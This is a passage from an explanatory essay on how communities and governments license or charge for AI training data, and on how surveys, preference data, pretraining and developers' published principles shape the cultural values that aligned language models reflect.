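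A user who breaks the terms automatically loses its rights but regains them if it corrects the breach within 30 days. The provider does not guarantee the data's quality and accepts only limited liability for damage. CIPIT also describes a restriction on commercial use, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction in the legal text. On Tarkowski's reading, the Californian developer could sell its voice assistant once it had delivered the benefit.

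The licence comes with a "split sheet", on which contributors agree their shares before they release anything. If three stations agree on 50, 30 and 20 percent, they receive 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 dollars from a payment of 10,000 dollars. Because the shares depend on what each station contributed to the dataset, nobody has to trace a model's answers back to particular recordings.

NOODL treats every country outside the World Bank's high-income group as developing. Tarkowski points out that this exempts China, so in April 2026 a large AI company in Shenzhen would have got the same free terms as the university in Nairobi. China is close to the high-income threshold, but the licence gives users five years to adjust after their country crosses it. Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, wrote its own version, the Esethu licence, which separates Africa from the rest of the world. That removes the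 advantage for Chinese companies, but it puts a university in Vietnam in the same group as a company in California.

Only one dataset used NOODL when Tarkowski wrote. It contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers, and the people who helped create it chose the licence in workshops. Tarkowski gives no figure for benefits received and records no breach. One recent dataset is too little evidence to judge the licence, though Tarkowski doubts whether communities could enforce its benefit clause.

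The licence's share-alike rule may also leave a gap for AI, because it covers only modified material that would need the provider's permission. If a court decided that a trained model is not a modified copy of the recordings, the university in Nairobi could train a model and pass it to the Californian developer, which would owe the stations nothing.

### What Te Hiku Media built with its recordings

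Te Hiku Media broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language, from Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing some 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train a speech recogniser, which by 2024 transcribed te reo with 92 percent accuracy. It has since built a transcription tool called Kaituhi, a pronunciation app called Rongo, and Papa Reo, a service that lets other software use its language models.

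A *kaitiaki* is roughly a guardian, and Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licences treat data as something to look after rather than own. The terms differ by product. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku remains guardian of the tool. A user who uploads a recording remains its guardian and can share it within their organisation, as far as the Māori customs attached to it allow. The same applies to speech that the tool sends to Papa Reo for processing, although the uploader may choose to let Te Hiku use it to improve the service.

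One clause bars anyone from using Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Without it, a competing developer could run thousands of hours of radio through the tool and train its own model on the transcripts. Other groups need Te Hiku's approval to adopt the licence. For Rongo, Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* makes Te Hiku the guardian of whatever people share through the app, so speakers give up more control than Kaituhi's users do.

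The licences for Kaituhi and Rongo contain no price list. Te Hiku refused an offer from Lionbridge, a US language company, of 45 dollars an hour for Māori speech, or 13,950 dollars for the 310 hours. The New Zealand government later granted Te Hiku 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years to develop Papa Reo. Keeping the recordings was therefore worth far more than selling them, but the money came from a government that wanted to support the language, and few communities can count on such support.

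Te Hiku has also received more requests about its licence than it can answer. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), it gives priority to Indigenous communities and people committed to helping them revive their languages, and invites everyone else to visit if they are in Kaitaia.

None of this keeps Māori speech out of other companies' models. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recogniser, lists 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its competition. Some of it may not be Māori, since the same paper found that much of the audio labelled Welsh was English. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's archive to get the Māori audio, so the licence could not have stopped the training even if everyone had obeyed it.

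### Labels that crawlers do not read

Traditional Knowledge labels are less demanding of users than licences are. Local Contexts, an organisation founded in 2010, provides a set of icons, and each community writes its own text for them. Communities might use a label to ask visitors to name the community, avoid commercial use, or listen to a story only in winter. The Passamaquoddy people of Maine have labelled recordings from 1890 held by the US Library of Congress.

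The labels state a community's wishes but do not create a contract. A librarian can read a label and act on it, but a crawler that checks for permission normally looks only at robots.txt, the site's file of requests to crawlers. That file has no field for a label, so a crawler could obey it and still copy every labelled page.

A label's icon will usually disappear when software extracts the text. If the label's wording survives, the model learns to predict it like any other sentence. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers remove labelled pages later. An archive that wants to enforce a label therefore has to back it with a technical barrier, such as a login.

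### India's plan to take away the right to refuse

The Bot Populi essay criticised *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). In it, a majority of the department's committee proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, but would receive a royalty. The proposal would remove the need for owners' consent to training, although India requires consent for the use of its genetic resources.

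The committee gave practical reasons. It estimated that the internet may hold work by a billion copyright owners, far too many to negotiate with one by one. Like the EFF, it expected individual licences to favour established companies, though its reason was that these companies have already collected their data. It rejected an opt-out because small creators may not know about it and cannot check whether developers respect it.

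Payment would pass through several hands:

1. A committee appointed by the government sets the royalty as a percentage of revenue.
2. Developers pay it to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training.
3. The collective divides the money among member organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or text.
4. Those organisations pay creators who have registered their works, including creators who are not members.

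DPIIT has not set a rate. At 1 percent, the developer with 10 billion dollars in revenue would pay 100 million. If half of that went to text and 5 million writers registered, an equal split would give each of them 10 dollars a year. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* makes the same objection in general terms, and adds that paying by the value of each work would be slow and subjective.

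The centre, at an Indian university, also objects to charging companies on worldwide revenue with no minimum, since a start-up can have revenue and still lose money. LexisNexis reports a DPIIT official's assurance that a company would start paying only once it commercialises its model, but this helps laboratories, not start-ups with early sales. The money collected may also fail to reach the people it is meant for. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) cites an Indian labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had piled up without reaching workers.

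The plan has stalled for now. The committee promised a second paper, on who owns what AI produces, by February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had not prepared one.

Meanwhile, an Indian court has weakened the case for paying for training data. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the lawsuit continues. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) explains that the judge provisionally treated training as research, which Indian copyright law permits if the use is fair. ANI had published the articles openly and had not blocked OpenAI's crawler. It had also offered OpenAI a licence for 7.5 million dollars in 2024, which the judge took as a sign that money could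 compensate for any harm.

The trial could still end differently, and Parliament could still pass DPIIT's plan. Until then, an Indian publisher that wants payment needs a paywall or a block on crawlers. The royalty plan might also encourage these barriers, because it covers only works that a developer can lawfully access. Owners who cannot refuse training could still block access to their works, and the Cyril Shroff Centre warns that the public would lose free access as a result.

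### Brazil's bill would leave the price to negotiation

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that takes nearly the opposite approach. Nonprofit researchers could use protected works freely within limits. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports that in other cases owners could forbid the use of their works, and developers would have to pay them for using the works to train any system offered commercially.

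The Senate's text does not set a percentage. Owners would bargain alone or through a collective body. The payment would have to be reasonable and take into account the developer's size and how far the model competes with the original works. A large newspaper group could do well under this, while a freelance journalist would depend on the collective body. Foreigners living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians the same right, so the health worker in Madagascar would get nothing until Madagascar passed a similar law.

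Senado Federal's slides from a Senate debate, *Impactos na comunicação social da IA Gen*, list worries raised in Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. One is that developers who train outside Brazil would owe nothing. Another is that publishers would keep the money. The government has proposed giving individual creators a right to payment that they cannot sign away.

In June, the Chamber's president postponed the vote on AI regulation until the two houses could agree (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, a committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute examined the possibility that deputies would delete the copyright section (IAB Nacional, *Indicação 76/2026*, 2026). A congressional advisory council debated payment for journalists again on 3 August (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores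 de conteúdo*, 2026).

### Free training in Japan, an opt-out in Europe

Japan has allowed copying of works for data analysis since 2019, including by companies. The copying must not be for enjoying the work as a reader or listener would, and it must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Owners receive no royalty and have no right to opt out. Singapore has a similar rule, but it requires lawful access to the work and overrides contracts that forbid the analysis.

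The EU allows commercial data mining too, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable, and many sites use robots.txt to do this.

Many large sites have used the opt-out. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that robots.txt fully restricted about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. Compliance is harder to establish. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, reported that about 13 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. However, TollBit benefits from publicity about the problem, and some of those bots were fetching pages to answer users' questions rather than for training.

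Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, developers name the largest public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. A small Malagasy site would probably fall outside that 10 percent, so its owner could not tell from the summary whether the model was trained on it. Large publishers can use the summary in negotiations, but it does not entitle anyone to payment.

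| Arrangement | Closest form in the treaties | Can the provider refuse? | How payment works | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOODL | Standard contract | Not if the user delivers the benefit | Provider names the benefit; free for developing countries | One dataset by April 2026; no published receipts |
| Kaitiakitanga licences | Permit | Yes, case by case | No fixed price | Te Hiku kept its recordings and built its own tools |
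| Traditional Knowledge labels | None; they are notices | No | None | Inform people; no sign that crawlers act on them |
| India's proposal | Levy | No | Share of worldwide revenue, through a collective | No law; second paper overdue |
| Brazil's bill | Permit with a negotiated contract | Yes | Bargaining, alone or collectively | Passed the Senate; the Chamber has postponed its vote |
| Japan's exception | None | No | None | In force since 2019 |
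| EU opt-out | Permit that applies only if the owner asks for it | Yes, in advance | None required | Widely used by large sites; no royalties |

### Trained in Japan, on Brazilian text, for sale in Europe

Suppose Brazil adopts the Senate's text, and a developer then copies a Brazilian newspaper's archive to servers in Japan, trains a model there and sells it in the EU. The developer ignored the newspaper's robots.txt file, which blocked AI crawlers.

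Copyright is territorial, so each country's law normally covers only what happens there. The copying and training took place in Japan, where they are probably legal. If Brazil's payment duty applies only to training in Brazil, the developer owes the newspaper nothing. People in the Chamber worried about this gap, and the Cyril Shroff Centre predicted the same for India's plan. Getty Images faced the same problem in Britain, where it did not press its claim over Stability AI's training because the training had happened elsewhere, as Mondaq notes.

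A Brazilian court could reason as the Delhi High Court did. OpenAI argued that Indian law did not reach its American servers. The judge provisionally found that storage there was only the "terminal step" in a chain that began with access to the articles from India. On that view, a country can apply its law because someone took the data from there. The newspaper would still have to prove what the developer copied, and then find assets in Brazil from which to collect. Winning on jurisdiction did not help ANI much, because the judge then found the training permissible.

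Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, developers who sell models in the EU should respect European opt-outs wherever they trained the models, so the newspaper's block could count. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the preamble has less legal force than the Act's articles, and any fine would go to public budgets. The newspaper would be in a stronger position if the model could reproduce its articles, because a Munich court held OpenAI liable in 2025 for song lyrics that its models reproduced almost word for word.

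A rule based on where sales take place avoids most of these difficulties, because the tax office needs to know only what the developer sold in the country, not where its servers were. Suppose the developer's 10 billion dollars of revenue includes 3 billion from the EU and 200 million from Brazil.

| Who charges 1 percent, and on what | Revenue covered (million dollars) | Payment (million dollars) |
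|---|---|---|
| Brazil, on models trained in Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil, on sales in Brazil | 200 | 2 |
| The EU, on sales in the EU | 3,000 | 30 |
| Brazil, on worldwide revenue | 10,000 | 100 |

Charging on worldwide revenue, as India's paper proposes, raises the most in theory. But the developer might leave Brazil, because the 100 million dollar charge would be half of what it earns there. If 50 countries each charged 1 percent of worldwide revenue, the developer would owe half its total revenue. If each country charged 1 percent only on sales within its borders, the combined bill could not exceed 1 percent of total revenue.

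A sale-based charge has the weakness that its money collects in rich markets. As with Mensch's levy, the EU would not have to send any of its 30 million dollars to a Brazilian newspaper. Moving money from where the sale happens to where the data came from would require an agreement between governments, or a law like Brazil's, which pays foreigners if their countries do the same for Brazilians.

### When the developer never signed

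Licences have a cross-border problem even when national laws are the same. Suppose a student at the Nairobi university breaches NOODL by posting the Malagasy recordings on a public website, and a Japanese developer downloads them. The developer never accepted the licence, so it has no contract with the stations. The stations can complain to the student, who has no money, and ask the website to delete the file.

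They would have to rely on copyright or related rights in the recordings to make a claim against the developer. Japanese law would probably permit the training, and its copyright exception does not require lawful access. No country has a duty to check that its developers respect NOODL, whereas the Nagoya Protocol requires user countries to make such checks for permits.

US courts may restrict contracts further. In 2024 Judge William Alsup held that the social network X could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system over public posts that belonged to its users. X had sued Bright Data, a company that scraped those posts. A community that puts uncopyrighted knowledge online under conditions could face the same argument. Its position would be stronger if people had to log in and agree to terms before they could reach the data.

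Trade agreements also limit what governments can do. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars the three governments from blocking cross-border transfers of data for business, with exceptions for legitimate public aims. A law that kept all Indigenous data inside Mexico would have to fit one of those exceptions. These commitments do not apply to NOODL's rule that data stay within developing countries, because that rule is a private licence condition. The agreement also bans customs duties on digital products but allows internal taxes, so a government could charge a levy on AI sales as long as it treated foreign and domestic companies alike.

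The United States could object to a levy that treats domestic and foreign companies alike, since American companies would pay most of it. It has no federal law requiring payment for training data, and President Trump said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. California, like the EU, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requirement comes with a royalty.

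The United States has already used trade policy against similar charges. Canada withdrew a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a trade agreement signed that October, Malaysia promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay into a domestic fund. Those measures did not concern training data, but a government planning an AI levy would have to expect the same pressure. Canada gave way even though its economy is far larger than those of most countries that might want to charge such a levy.

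## Whose values do aligned models reflect, and what does preference data decide?

A royalty can pay people for their data without giving their views any weight in the finished model. The aligned models that researchers have tested mostly give secular and individualist answers, whether the developer is American, European or Chinese. Preference data explains only part of this, because pretraining text, example conversations and the developer's written principles also shape a model's answers. In two experiments, the example conversations had more effect than the preference comparisons that followed them.

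### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

The usual way to measure whose values a model reflects is to ask it questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. Two datasets from 2023 established this method. OpinionQA, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, used American polls, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, used international polls from the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey asks people about religion, family, work and politics, and its latest wave collected answers from 93,728 people between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

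Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four models and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Egypt, Kenya, India and Mexico. They scored the gap from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible). With the plain English question, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37, or roughly one step on a question with four options.

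Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the model gives a single answer to a question that people in a country answer differently. If half the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree, any single answer has a gap of 0.5. The changes between prompts are therefore more informative than the gap. A positive number in the table means the prompt brought the model closer to the country's answers.

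| Model | Gap in English | Question in the local language | Told the user's country | Told to answer as a person from there | Asked to predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

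Translating the question barely improved the fit, and for three of the models it made the fit slightly worse. On average, then, people who write to a chatbot in their own language get answers no closer to their compatriots' views than the answers they would get in English.

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, and cut GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth. GPT-5.4's training evidently gave it information about Jordanian or Indian opinion that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. The improvement came mostly on religion, gender roles and work, which are the subjects of the best-known stereotypes. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult for the models.

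Other researchers place models on the map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made from the survey's results. One axis runs from traditional, religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to place twelve models on such a map, using ten questions and data from 88 countries. The ten they could place all landed in the self-expression half. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.66 on that dimension, while two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, scored 3.38 and 3.28. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of where its model will land. The remaining two of the twelve refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, Meta's Llama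 3.1, refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, and its refusals may reflect a decision Meta made about values.

### Where questionnaires mislead

A model's position on the map is much less precise than those decimals suggest. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated each question, reworded the instructions in 30 ways, and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation from repeating + variation from rewording) ÷ differences between models.

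The ratio adds how far a model's answer moves when a question is repeated and when it is reworded, then divides the total by how much the models differ from each other. If repeating a question moves the answer by 0.5 points, rewording it moves the answer by 1 point, and the models differ by 1 point, the ratio is 1.5, and nobody can reliably tell that model from the others. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

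These results are a good reason not to rank models by culture. They cast less doubt on the finding that all ten models lean the same way, because on average both changes of tone moved the models further towards secular and self-expression values.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar instability in five larger models. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the words it stood for. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

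Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference. An earlier study asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in one country and in another, and concluded that the model valued nationalities differently. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using a scale with no neutral option, and again got a ranking. When they added "No preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

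A survey answer may not predict what a model does, either. Khan and colleagues therefore tested a task closer to real use. They had a model rewrite job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, then had the five models choose between the versions. The choices changed when the models had to give reasons first, or when the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager, so a company could get different hiring recommendations from the same model without mentioning culture.

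The researchers also told models to answer as people from particular countries. With one published prompt, the average gap between the models' answers and people's answers was six times the gap between different countries' answers. A better prompt reduced this to about twice the gap between countries. By this measure, French respondents' answers would be closer to Jordanians' answers than those of a model told to answer as a Jordanian.

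### What people choose in everyday requests

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, wrote 60 ordinary requests for travel tips, help with writing and the like, rather than abstract survey questions. They prepared three answers to each request. Most of these varied along the two dimensions of the map, with one answer at each end and one balanced. Nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favorites from these three answers and a standard one from a Llama model. The team then let 21 models answer the same requests freely.

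People in every country were spread around the middle. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner and covered the preferences of only 41 percent of the people. That figure is fairly generous to the models, because the team took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension and counted everyone who scored at least that high on both.

Each person saw only about seven requests for each dimension, so chance accounts for some of the spread among people, but it can't explain why 21 models from different developers ended up in the same corner. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Language had a larger effect here than in the survey experiment, perhaps because free-form answers leave more room for it.

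This uniformity also limits what models can learn from preference data. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model proposes four secular answers, religious annotators can only choose the one they dislike least. The models Zhang and colleagues tested did not produce a single traditional answer, or a single survival answer, in 60 to 80 percent of sets of four.

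When the team asked a model to write, at once, four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. The models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

### Who supplies the comparisons

Many preference datasets come from a very small group of annotators, who sometimes work for the developer, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In one case, 89.1 percent of the annotators were men, and their median age was 26.

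Volunteers don't represent the world much better. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models and vote for one. *mR3* (2025) reports that a release of about 140,000 votes covers 126 languages, but 52 percent of the votes are in English, 10 percent in Polish, 7 percent in Russian and 5 percent in Chinese. Polish has far fewer speakers than Chinese, so the shares mainly reflect who visits the site.

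PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was the first large attempt to do better. It recorded conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 models, mostly about values and controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers found that the choice of people affected which models ranked highest. But recruiting more varied annotators was not enough. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on PRISM, four common methods had difficulty teaching them traditional or survival values because the answers that people had rated were so alike.

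Zhang and colleagues used their more varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. Written explanations accompany 44 percent of the judgements. The dataset is open, but only one of the five countries is in Asia and none is in Africa.

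Several newer efforts go further in one direction or another:

| Dataset | Where the preferences come from | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Native annotators score answers from 1 to 10 for cultural fit | Several languages and cultures |
| compar:IA | Visitors to a French government website compare answers | Mostly French; tens of thousands of votes planned for each new language |
| PLURAL | Software turns existing survey answers into comparisons | 20 countries, about 500,000 examples |

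*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) lists CARE among its training sources, and *compar:IA* (2026) sets out the French plans. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on its data brought models up to 27.7 percent closer to a country's survey profile than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. The method is cheap and reaches many countries quickly. But nobody in those countries compared any answers to build the dataset. Instead, software converts a person's survey response about religion, for example, into a preference about how a chatbot should talk.

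### How pooling turns a majority into a habit

To turn comparisons into scores, a reward model usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers 1 and 2 have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and a larger difference in scores raises the chance for the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

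Now suppose two groups judge the earlier pair of answers about periwinkle tea, where answer 1 only recommends a doctor and answer 2 also takes the healers seriously. Group A prefers answer 1 in 80 percent of comparisons and group B in 10 percent. If group B supplies a share *s* of the data, the pooled preference for answer 1 is

0.8 × (1 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s* = 0.8 − 0.7*s*.

| Group B's share of the data | Pooled preference for answer 1 | Score difference, *r*₁ − *r*₂ |
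|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Doubling group B's share from 10 to 20 percent reduces the score difference by a third, but answer 1 still scores higher. The ranking reverses only when group B supplies more than about 43 percent of the comparisons. The threshold is below half because group B feels more strongly about the answers than group A does.

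The next stage of training can exaggerate the majority. In the standard theory, training makes the model give each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β*r*),

where β sets how strongly the scores count. If both answers were equally likely before and β is 1, the model gives answer 1 in 73 percent of cases when group B supplies a tenth of the data, just as the annotators would. If β is 5, it gives answer 1 in 99.3 percent of cases. Doubling group B's share then lowers this only to 96.5 percent. A third of the annotators would have chosen the other answer, but users almost never see it.

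The example assumes the reward model can't distinguish the groups. If group A writes in English and group B in Malagasy, the reward model may learn a different preference for each language. Pooling most harms people who share a language with a larger group, such as English speakers in Kenya.

Datasets can hide annotators' disagreement altogether. The popular dataset HelpSteer2 at first included only the average score from its five annotators, and their individual judgements were added later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that when developers train on pooled labels, a model gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators agreed or were nearly split.

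### Separate models and protection for the worst-off group

One alternative is to train a separate model for each group. *PALMs* (2026) does this for the five countries in Community Alignment. Group B would then get answer 2 without needing a majority.

Building a separate model for each group would need far more data. Community Alignment has about 47,000 comparisons per country on average, fewer than some of the experiments below needed to change a model's values. Someone would also have to choose the groups. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed, so a single model for India would still misrepresent many Indians. A developer could instead adapt the model to each user, but the developer would then have to guess or record users' religion and politics, and might end up telling them what it thinks their group wants to hear.

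Another alternative keeps one model but chooses the answer that does best for the least satisfied group. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose a third answer explains what doctors and healers each know about periwinkle, and the groups find the answers acceptable as follows:

| | Group A (90% of people) | Group B (10%) | Average over everyone | Less satisfied group |
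|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 80% | 10% | 73% | 10% |
| Answer 2 | 20% | 90% | 27% | 20% |
| Answer 3 | 60% | 55% | 59.5% | 55% |

Ordinary pooling selects answer 1, while the worst-off rule selects answer 3. Under answer 3, group B gains 45 points and group A loses 20, but group A is so much larger that fewer people overall get an answer they find acceptable. The worst-off rule also gives a group of a thousand people as much power as one of a hundred million, so people would have a reason to split into smaller groups, just as they might claim dialects as separate languages if a fund paid by language. If a group has few annotators, its apparent dissatisfaction may be mostly noise. Protecting the worst-off group makes more sense for answers that could harm or insult people than for matters of style.

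### What a model brings from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model and keeps some of that model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had the reward models score every word they could produce as an answer. Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest.

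Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, changing only the starting model and the amount of data. The gap narrowed with more data and was largely gone after about 100,000 comparisons, but it remained when they started from Qwen.

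These tests used short answers and small models, and covered only a few values. Llama and Gemma are both American, so nationality does not explain the difference between them. Still, the experiment shows that even when one group supplies all the comparisons, the result can depend on which base model the developer picked.

Pretraining also matters because, under the formula for the final model, how often it gives each answer depends partly on how often it did so before preference training. In the example with β at 5, a model that gave both answers equally often before preference training gives answer 1 99.3 percent of the time afterward. If it had given answer 1 only once in a hundred times, the same scores would bring it to 59 percent.

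### Example conversations against comparisons

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separately measured how a model's values change during training on example conversations and during the preference training that follows. They saved copies of small Llama and Qwen models throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

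The example conversations changed the models' answers quickly and by a large amount. WildChat, a collection of people's chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in one Llama model. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Neither collection was chosen for its politics. AI systems had written the answers in both, so the new models picked up some of the older models' habits.

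Preference training then changed much less on most topics. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is a little too strong for their results, since two of the three methods they tried raised supportive answers about climate change by 20 and 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to popular preference datasets, in which the two answers usually differ in length or tone but take much the same position, so choosing between them gives little information about values.

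To check this, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. With this dataset, the training method did affect the results. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the comparisons without a reward model, raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when the data favoured them. When the data favoured opposition, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The method that uses a reward model hardly changed the answers, because it penalises the main model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

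*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. On World Values Survey questions, the base model's answers varied somewhat more than people's do. Training on example conversations removed about half of the model's variation, a drop of 0.63 on a scale where people's variation is 1, while making its answers less than one percentage point more accurate. Preference training restored only 0.05.

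Later training doesn't always change models in the same direction, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after it. Llama became more likely to let a person's preference override a cultural norm, while models from DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), later training brought a small open model, OLMo 2, closer to the World Values Survey. The direction seems to depend on what each developer puts into the training.

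These experiments show that adding annotators from a country can change little if the answers those annotators compare already agree. None of the experiments used the preference data of the largest developers, who keep it secret and may have much more of it, with sharper contrasts between the answers.

### Guidelines, AI judges and written principles

Developers also decide how annotators should judge. Suppose a developer instructs annotators to reject any answer that treats a remedy without clinical trials as credible. Malagasy annotators who follow this instruction would have to choose the answer that only mentions the doctor, whatever they think of healers. The dataset would record their nationality even though their choices reflected the developer's judgement. None of the experiments above tested how much such instructions matter, and a study that gave the same annotators two different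 sets of guidelines would be worth running.

Annotators have no say when an AI system makes the comparisons. UltraFeedback, one of the two preference datasets in Bhatia and colleagues' first test, consists of such AI judgements. A country could therefore supply many annotators without influencing a model trained this way.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies around the world have begun to publish the principles they want their models to follow, with little independent guidance. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though the model may not always live up to it.

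OpenAI took a similar step in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises the company's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, companies that build on its models choose within those limits, and users choose within what is left. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults these customers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

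OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to the value labeled self-expression on the survey map, so the lean toward self-expression that researchers measure in aligned models may be partly intentional. A developer that chose this value in advance could keep it even if it collected comparisons from every country.

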